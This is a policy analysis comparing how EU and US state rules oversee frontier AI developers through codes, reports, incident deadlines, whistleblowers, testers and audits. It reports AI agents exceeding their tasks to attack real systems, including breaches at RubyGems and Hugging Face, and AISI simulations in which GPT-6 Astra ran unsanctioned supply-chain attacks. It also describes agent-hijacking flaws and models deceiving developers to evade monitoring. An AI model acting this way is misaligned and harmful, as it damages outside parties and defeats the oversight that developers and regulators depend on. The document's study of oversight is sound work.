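To sign the code of practice, a company has a senior executive sign a form and email it to the AI Office. A company can sign at any time, leave out a chapter, or withdraw later. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the main benefit of signing is that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the company adheres to the code. The AI Office also promised some patience with companies that could not carry out every measure immediately after signing.

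OpenAI, xAI and Meta made three different choices.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and security only | None |
| How it shows that it meets the safety duties | By following the code | By following the code | By other adequate means |
| How it shows that it meets the transparency and copyright duties | By following the code | By other adequate means | By other adequate means |

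The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as full signatories. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code in July 2026, days before the AI Office could begin to enforce the rules.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code as "overreach", TechInformed reported. xAI still made the same commitments on severe risks as OpenAI.

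Meta refused to sign any of the code. It claimed that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). Meta must still meet the four duties in Article 55. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares these measures with those in the code. It also warns companies that have not signed the code to expect more requests for information and for access to test their models, because it will know less about what they are doing.

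Meta gains the freedom to choose its own method. A signatory has to judge most of the severe risks using the code's system of tiers. Meta could propose something else, such as a numerical limit on the probability of a disaster, and argue that it works at least as well. But it would have to convince the regulator, perhaps after it had already built its testing programme around the idea.

A signature also covers only one version of the code. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years, and signatories will then be invited to sign the new version. A company that dislikes a stricter code can presumably decline to sign it, as Meta did with the first. The chairs had wanted a way to make emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

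### How a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable

Article 55 requires a developer to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how far. Under the code, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act contains such a rule.

The signatory first lists the risks. Four are compulsory (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), and the signatory must look for others. For each of the four, it defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. In its framework, the signatory must then describe how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method. It must also outline the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimate when it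 will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It builds an imitation of a well-defended company network and lets the model attack it many times without human help. The developer decides that a model would be too dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards if it broke in on 50% of attempts. The code requires a safety margin, because testers may miss some of what the model can do, the model may improve after the test, and users may find ways around the safeguards. The developer sets the margin at 15 percentage points, so its working limit is 35%.

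The model succeeds on 40% of attempts. It would have passed without the margin, but with it the developer has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess the risk again. The developer might then limit access to security professionals whose identity it has checked, conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, and go ahead.

A competitor could run the same test, set its tier at 80% with a margin of 5 points, and release an equally capable model to everybody, and it would also have followed the steps in the code. The code requires both companies to have a tier, a margin and a rule for stopping, but each company chooses the test, the percentage and the size of the margin, and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. The code doesn't require a risk estimate to be a number, since a label such as "moderate" is enough.

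The competitor would still have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it and, before the model goes on the market, a report justifying the release. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but neither document needs its approval, so this is not the approval step in Braithwaite's model.

The code provides some grounds for challenging a developer's risk tiers. It requires tiers to be "appropriate" and the framework to be "state-of-the-art", and signatories accept that the text should be read with its purpose in mind. A tier that no model could ever reach, which the American state laws would allow, would technically meet the code's requirement for a tier above the model's current level, but the developer would struggle to explain how it keeps the risk acceptable. If most companies set their limit near 50%, a limit of 80% would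 look well behind the state of the art. But if all companies relaxed their limits together, the state of the art might become less strict too.

Companies choose their own level of risk, but they have to choose it in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees this as the main benefit, because companies then cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. That is a little too generous, since a signatory can update its framework, including the tiers, as long as it keeps the document state-of-the-art and records how and why it changed. A company can therefore try to loosen a limit before a big release, but it must send the new text and the reasons to the AI Office within days. In California it would have up to 30 days to publish them.

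The developer also decides how much say outsiders have. Its framework must describe whether and how input from governments or other outsiders influences the decision to proceed, but the developer seems to be allowed to state that such input has no influence.

Who inside the company makes the decision is not yet settled. The code requires signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, fifteen months after the experts finished the code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to interpret that requirement and offered developers a detailed checklist. Such guidance is another form of rule-writing, because it can make a vague measure quite specific without anyone amending the code.

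### Did industry have too much influence?

Critics of the code can point out that developers had their own workshops with its drafters, and that the final text lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, much as the Seoul commitments did. The code also measures a company's work against the state of the art, so it relies partly on practices that the same companies developed. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that the co-chairs of the working group, which followed the drafting, welcomed the final version but urged the Commission and the member states to resist efforts to dilute the code.

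Defenders reply that independent experts wrote the text and that more than a thousand participants commented on it. The number of participants is poor evidence because it doesn't show whose comments the chairs adopted. The code's content is better evidence, since it obliges signatories to hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable, build in a safety margin and give outside evaluators access. Companies writing rules for themselves would probably have left some of that out. Meta's refusal to sign is only weak evidence for the same conclusion, because companies often complain about rules they have already softened.

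The objection is strongest on the level of acceptable risk, but lobbying is not the only possible reason that none was set. The Act did not specify one, and the experts had no accepted method for calculating it. An expert panel without company involvement might also have asked developers to propose their own tiers.

### Is the code really voluntary?

The opposite complaint is that the code is in effect binding law. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its measures at greater length, and the Commission advises doing so by comparing them with the code. On this view, 13 unelected experts wrote rules that every frontier developer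 must match in practice.

The Commission answers that the Act imposes the duties and the code only offers one way to meet them. It asks non-signatories more questions because it has less information about them. The law supports this answer. Meta refused to sign without breaking any rule, signatories can withdraw at any time, and in July 2026 the EU gave up the one power that might have brought the code closer to general law.

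In practice the complaint is about half right. A regulator with a short, vague statute and one detailed document it has already judged adequate will naturally judge companies against that document. How much freedom companies have if they don't sign depends on whether the AI Office will accept a method from Meta that differs substantially from the code. If it accepts only close copies, companies that don't sign will still have to do most of what the code requires.

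### The standards meant to follow

Under the Act, developers may rely on the code "until a harmonised standard is published", and *Article 56* directs the AI Office to encourage changes to codes as standards emerge. The European standardisation organisations write these standards. A developer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers, which the code cannot give.

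The code may have to serve for a long time. Standards meant to support the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes AI in some regulated products, arrived so late that legislators postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request more standards without undue delay, but this too applies to high-risk systems, not frontier models.

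A standard could set common risk tiers, which would take the most important remaining decision away from individual developers, or it could copy the code's procedure and let each developer define its own tiers. Company engineers do much of the work on the committees that write European standards, and those committees have no equivalent of the code's independent chairs, so the argument about industry influence would probably resume.

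## Monitoring through reports and information requests

Authorities get most of what they know about a frontier model from the company that trained it. The company holds the training logs, test results and weights, and no regulator in these regimes observes training runs. Outside testers and auditors provide some independent evidence. Otherwise, authorities depend on what the developer publishes, files or tells them on request, and on what employees choose to disclose.

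In the voluntary period, developers mostly chose what to disclose. The one exception was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe the training to the Department of Commerce, state who owned the weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of its adversarial tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

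The order set no standard that a model had to meet and gave the department no power to stop a training run. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. American developers then had no comparable duty until SB 53 took effect almost a year later, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

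### What developers publish

The state laws rely heavily on publication. A large developer must publish its safety framework, as well as a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially updated frontier model. According to METR, the report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how involved outside evaluators were, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. Frontier developers with less revenue publish only basic facts. Under the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk, these include a way for the public to contact the company, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

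Anyone can read these documents, and a state attorney general can compare them with what the company does, but they may contain little detail. According to the analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. One developer could probably comply by writing a paragraph on each test, while a competitor published fifty pages.

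The EU code gives the regulator more information than the American laws do, and gives the public less. A signatory sends its full framework and model reports to the AI Office, and publishes summaries only if they are necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risks.

### What developers send in confidence

The EU model report is the most detailed document that any of these regimes requires. It describes the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation, and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It also covers how the developer identified and analysed those risks, what safeguards it added, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers file it through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission also uses to receive frameworks and incident reports.

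Besides the report, developers must keep a larger body of technical documentation up to date, including details of how they developed the model. The AI Office sees this documentation only on request. According to the European Commission, national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information on their behalf if they need it for their own supervision.

California's confidential reports are narrower and cover only the risk from models that a company uses internally. A public report at release would come too late if a model did damage before then, for instance by running as an agent on the company's own servers and getting around the controls there. Every large developer therefore sends the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal for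 these summaries and for incident reports.

New York will require developers to send similar summaries to DFS. In both states, the default is one summary every three months. In California, the developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" just by telling Cal OES in writing, according to the statutory text on the Cal OES website, but in New York DFS has to agree to the change.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
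|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | DFS | AI Office |
| Main confidential report | Summary of assessments of risk from internal use | Summary of assessments of risk from internal use | Full model report and unredacted framework |
| When | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule DFS accepts | Model report before the model goes on the market; framework within five business days of confirming it |
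| What the recipient may do | Pass it to other parts of the state government or to federal authorities | Pass it to other government bodies, including the attorney general | Question the developer, demand more information or start formal enforcement |

Requiring a summary of "any assessment" also leaves open what happens if a company makes no assessment. The company could not easily ignore the risks of internal use, because its framework must cover them and it must follow its framework. But it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them. Neither state requires companies to submit the full assessment, so an official who doubts a summary can't simply check it against the full document.

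Who receives the reports also affects enforcement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original RAISE Act gave the attorney general access to developers' unredacted safety protocols and required incident reports to be sent there as well. The final version sends reports to DFS instead, while the attorney general still brings most of the lawsuits. DFS will therefore have to recognise a problem and pass it on before the attorney general learns of it.

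### Incident reports

When something goes wrong, developers have deadlines.

| Regime | Type of incident | First report due within | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DFS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
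| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

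New York's deadline is a fifth of California's, but the definition of an incident probably matters more. Davis Polk lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test of deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

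Only the last kind covers a near miss. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anybody with them, none of the state laws would clearly require a report, while the EU code would give the developer five days to report the theft. But a model that deceived its developer without doing any damage would not clearly fit any of the code's four types.

The reports also differ in depth. SB 53, as published on the legal database CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A few sentences could meet these requirements. The EU code requires an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures the developer has taken or recommends. While an incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must also send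 a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in California, and will be able to do so in New York. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose which public reports to read, and DFS will have similar discretion. Under the EU code, developers must tell users, and companies that build products on their models, how to report incidents.

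Cal OES must send legislators a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report must combine and anonymise the incidents, so it may show that a problem is common without identifying the companies involved. New York, like California, can accept reports made under a federal standard instead of its own, but Davis Polk notes that no such standard exists yet.

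### Disclosure statements

New York also requires a large developer to register by filing a disclosure statement with DFS before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the developer's contact details and its current and recent owners. The developer must renew it every two years and whenever the information changes materially, and must pay a share of the state's costs of running the new office. Illinois requires a similar statement every year, while California doesn't require one.

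The basic statement contains almost no information about safety, but it gives officials a contact for emergencies. DFS can ask for more information in it, so it may become more useful. The EU's nearest equivalent contains more about the technology. The European Commission explains that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This lets the AI Office start asking about a model before it goes on sale.

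### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. In California, SB 53 protects two groups of employees. Those who assess or manage risk may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. They can go to the attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with authority over the matter. Other employees are protected when they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, including by departing from its own framework. Neither protection covers an engineer outside the risk team who reports something dangerous but lawful.

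SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell the company's leaders about those reports. This resembles the compliance group in Braithwaite's model, except that Braithwaite's compliance director had a duty to go to the authorities, while SB 53 only protects employees who choose to.

Illinois's law goes somewhat further, adding reporting routes through a workplace hotline and the state emergency agency. It also bars retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation, without specifying who may receive the disclosure. METR thinks this might protect an employee who goes to the press. New York's final law has no whistleblower section. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, told MultiState that existing labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the original section. His argument is stronger for clear violations than for dangers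 the law doesn't address.

The EU's AI Office now has the dedicated channel that the code's chairs asked for. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with model developers, and a separate channel for companies that build on the models and suspect a violation. The AI Office treats reports as confidential. But the EU Whistleblowing Directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law, which presumably excludes most of the people who train frontier models in California.

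### The AI Office begins to ask

All these channels depend on someone else choosing to send information, but Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and information from a developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline, and the office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before sending it.

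Until August 2026, the Commission could rely only on dialogue with developers. In March, an AI Office official complained that the larger developers were reluctant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Some smaller developers had been more forthcoming. The Commission still calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough.

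Those powers began on 2 August, and the first requests went out later that month. A lawyer who represents developers in the EU gives the date as 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). This fits an interview of 26 August in which the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the requests had gone out that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). News reports give different dates because the Commission also announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

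More than 30 companies did not all get questions about catastrophic risk. Virkkunen said that the copyright questions went to more than 30, while the safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models. She explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others. The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how a developer stops people, or an AI, from stealing its model
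- how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does with their recommendations
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

The Commission named no recipients in August. In October Virkkunen spoke about the requests again at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the same report, the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those from August, so it is unclear whether the two companies were sent new letters or had already received the August ones.

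A company must answer the Commission's requests. If it ignores one, the Commission can send a second and then fine it for not responding. The answers may also lead to a formal investigation. In a post quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests "a necessary first step" but not enough on their own to enforce the Act. That seems right, but they do give developers more reason to answer than they had before August, when they could decline a question with little consequence.

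### When the developer has not noticed

A developer can report an incident only if it notices the event and recognises that it is serious enough to report. Both conditions mattered in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. The site stopped accepting new users for four days from 12 May, and its operator removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Independent security researchers did not publicly connect OpenAI's agents with the incident until four months later.

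OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they had carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information. It could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had never filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

OpenAI may not have known in May what its agents had done. If so, it missed no deadline under the EU code, because the deadline runs from when a developer learns that its model was involved. The deadline under SB 53 also runs from discovery. A company with poor logs could therefore comply for months without reporting the trouble its model was causing elsewhere.

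If OpenAI did know, the weakness lies in the Act's definition of a "serious incident". As Euractiv notes, the AI Act leaves it unclear how grave an incident must be, so Soares is too certain in writing that it required a report on RubyGems. OpenAI had reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, but not another case in which agents turned a German-language website into their own message board. This suggests that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

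In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that companies now decide how, when and what to report. This is fair about what they report, since the developer first judges whether an event counts, and often nobody else knows enough to dispute it. It slightly overstates their control over how and when, because deadlines and required contents are in force in both California and the EU.

Reports from the public could fill part of this gap, but only if the victim can identify the cause. The operator of RubyGems could see malicious files, but OpenAI was much better placed to find out which of its agents had been active there. A form on a state website does not connect those two pieces of evidence, and in this case outside researchers had to do that.

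Reporting duties even give a company a small incentive not to monitor too closely, since better monitoring turns up more incidents it must report. The laws partly offset this incentive. The EU code requires developers to track incidents as well as report them, and the state laws require each framework to describe how the developer identifies them. Public embarrassment also seems to prompt some disclosure. Days after the RubyGems revelations, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

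### Who reads the reports

A regulator also needs people who can tell a good report from a poor one. For example, a model report might state that a model failed in every attempt to break into a test network. If the testers made 20 attempts, this is weak evidence, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time. With 200 attempts, that chance would be less than one in a billion. An official without specialist training might accept the result as stated, but a specialist would ask how many attempts the testers made, whether the model had enough time and tools, and whether the testers used a version that refuses to help with hacking.

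The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported Virkkunen's figure of 40 out of the Office's 140 staff, which counted everyone who works on AI safety. If the code's chairs were right that their text concerns about 5 to 15 companies, the unit has between two and seven people per company. That is enough to read the reports carefully, but perhaps not to repeat much of the work behind them.

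The unit can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and it gets help from the EU's cybersecurity agency. The think tank Pour Demain still judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The extra staff would matter most if several developers had incidents at once, as happened in the summer of 2026.

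The American states have fewer resources. New York's office got its first full-time employee only in September, though it has until January to prepare. Cal OES runs its reporting portal through the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff should be able to understand reports of stolen passwords or breached servers. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological virus takes different expertise, which SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to have.

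SB 53 does not give Cal OES a power to require information like the one in Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If a summary omitted the number of attempts, the office could ask the developer for it, but the statute would not require the developer to answer.

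## Monitoring through outside testers and auditors

Outsiders can check on a developer by testing its models or auditing the company. Testing shows what a model can do, and sometimes what it does without being asked. Auditing shows whether the company followed its procedures. At the Vanhoose mine, a tester would have measured how much weight the roof could bear, while an auditor would have compared the roof supports with the approved plan.

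Auditing a developer's compliance with a safety framework and testing its model for danger can produce different results. A developer can fully follow a weak framework and still release a dangerous model, or ignore half of a strict one and release a model that turns out to be harmless.

A developer that controls an outside test or audit can easily weaken it, so the table compares who picks the assessor, who pays, what the assessor can see and who learns the result.

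| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests models (UK) | The government, if the developer agrees to a test | The government | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer and the government; the public if AISI publishes |
| CAISI tests models (US) | The government, if the developer agrees to a test | The government | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer and the government; the public if CAISI publishes |
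| External evaluators test models (EU code) | The developer | Usually the developer, which must ensure that evaluators have adequate resources | Enough to assess the risks; at least 20 business days recommended | The AI Office, through the model report |
| AI Office tests models (Article 92) | The AI Office, which can appoint experts | Presumably the Commission | The model and, if needed, its source code; fines for refusal | The AI Office |
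| Auditors check developers (Illinois, from 2028) | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under security restrictions | The developer in full; the state and the public in redacted form |

### Testing by agreement in the UK

No British law obliges a developer to give AISI a model, so the institute has to ask, and the developer decides whether to agree and on what terms. AISI's main role is to test new kinds of model before and after release, as Rough explains in *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix problems, and later tests can use methods that did not exist when the model came out.

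Companies have good reasons to agree to testing by AISI. It employs over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the UK's minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). That is nearly three times the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit. The testing costs the developer little, and AISI cannot fine a company for anything it finds.

When AISI finds a weakness, it tells the developer, which decides what to do. In 2025, for example, AISI looked for ways around the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. In September, OpenAI reported giving the testers versions of its models that refuse almost nothing and letting them read its safety monitor's reasoning. AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards in response.

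If OpenAI had disagreed, AISI could have published its findings or gone to ministers, but there was no frontier AI law that AISI or ministers could have used to stop the release. AISI publishes technical reports and summaries of many of its tests. It has reason to withhold some details, because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would also help attackers.

### A test of GPT-6 Astra

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents instructed only to complete a cybersecurity test attacked real systems outside it. AISI wrote its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing, then checked whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had placed at its critical level for cyberattack capabilities, would behave the same way.

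AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which Astra was asked to complete a cybersecurity evaluation before its public release. The testers used a tool called Petri, in which other language models simulate the outside world. When Astra typed a command, a language model made up the computer's reply, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The testers also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that should block cyberattacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

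GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust, in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). For instance, it used fake identities to push malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

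The 29.2% figure doesn't predict how often Astra will attack somebody while working for customers, because they use the model with its filters on and most of them don't ask it to take a hacking test. A model may also behave differently if it detects a simulation. The comparison with the older models is more informative, because they had the same chance to detect it. It suggests that the tendency to attack got worse from one generation to the next, which OpenAI's customers could not have learned from a list of the model's abilities.

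AISI tests abilities as well. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built Zero Energy, an imitation of a company network that had gone through a security review. Its designers planted no way in, so a model had to find a weakness they did not know about. Both Astra models solved it, again with their safeguards off. AISI published the result on 1 December, when GPT-6 Astra was already public.

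OpenAI released Astra after the supply-chain test. It may still have taken the finding into account, since the filters may well stop most of these attacks. But OpenAI alone decided whether to release it. Under the EU code, a signatory would at least have to explain to a regulator why the remaining risk was acceptable.

### When the models stopped arriving

AISI's access became less reliable in September 2026. According to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly all without giving AISI advance access.

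This time the obstacle was the White House, which had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, as Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), citing Politico. A senior official justified the request by saying "they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more practical reason, that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

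The administration later reversed its decision, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (summarised in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day, the British government said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the US government. The interruption seems to have lasted about three weeks, and the public was already using the models by the time it ended.

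### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US testing body much like AISI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of the Department of Commerce that develops technical standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give it access to models before and after release.

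CAISI also reports its findings to developers. In 2025 it discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

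Like AISI, CAISI cannot write binding safety rules or fine developers. But it is part of the US government, which has other ways to pressure companies headquartered there. In July, the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). The September request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, not CAISI, and both developers apparently complied. Since AISI and CAISI have much the same formal powers, the difference in their access that month came from their governments' influence over the developers.

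### Evaluators under the EU code

The EU code makes developers responsible for arranging outside tests. According to METR, a signatory should bring in outside evaluators for every new frontier model, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the outside evaluation if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. It can also proceed without one if it searches seriously and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

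According to the code, the access evaluators need depends on the risk. It may include a version of the model with few safeguards, the written reasoning the model produces before it answers, the internal numbers it computes along the way, its training data, or the results of earlier tests. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days (about four weeks) with the model before release. That is a long time for a company that releases two major models in about a month, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026.

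Because the developer picks the evaluator, it can choose one that runs lenient tests or asks for little access, and an evaluator that wants more work has some reason to oblige. The AI Office can counter this because the developer's model report must describe what outside evaluators did. The office also asked about outside evaluators in its August requests.

Outsiders also have trouble judging an evaluation if they see only part of it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Some redaction is reasonable, because a good evaluator sees trade secrets and security weaknesses. But readers cannot tell whether a missing passage would have revealed these or embarrassed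 the company, though in the EU a regulator can ask.

### The AI Office's own tests

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model after consulting the board of member states. The Office can do this to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the answers to its information requests are insufficient. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, especially after its panel of independent experts has issued a formal alert.

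The AI Office can start with a structured dialogue about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request source code and access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means. The request must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which matters because the AI Office's own evaluation unit is small.

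Unlike AISI, the AI Office can compel developers to let it test models sold in Europe, and refusal is punishable. It also chooses the tests and the testers, so a developer cannot pick lenient ones.

AISI may still get access to a model sooner than the AI Office does. The Act does not require the AI Office to test a model before release, and the office can conduct a compliance evaluation only after it has requested information and found the answers insufficient. A developer could release a model and several successors in that time. The evaluation power in Article 92 is therefore more useful as a threat to make developers answer information requests than as a routine inspection.

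### Illinois's audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent audit of AI developers' safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. According to METR, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement, read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

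Suppose a developer's framework requires two employees to approve every copy of its model weights, and an auditor who checks the year's access records finds 400 copies, 12 of which had only one approval. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend corrections. It must also assess the company's internal controls. That assessment might reveal a flaw that an outside tester with access only to the model could not find, such as software that let engineers skip the second approval by marking a job as urgent.

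If the framework required only one approval, the auditor would find no violation in the same 400 copies. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and whether it published the required reports on its models. The statute does not direct the auditor to judge whether one approval is enough or whether a model is safe, so a developer that set its danger threshold far too high could still pass every year.

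The audit still fills a gap in the state laws. In California, an attorney general who wants to know whether a company follows its framework must rely on public documents, a whistleblower or an investigation. In Illinois, an auditor with access to internal records will check every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. The developer must post a summary and a redacted version of the audit report online within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general and the state emergency agency also get the redacted version. Both can ask for access to the full version, which the developer must keep until five years after it stops deploying the model.

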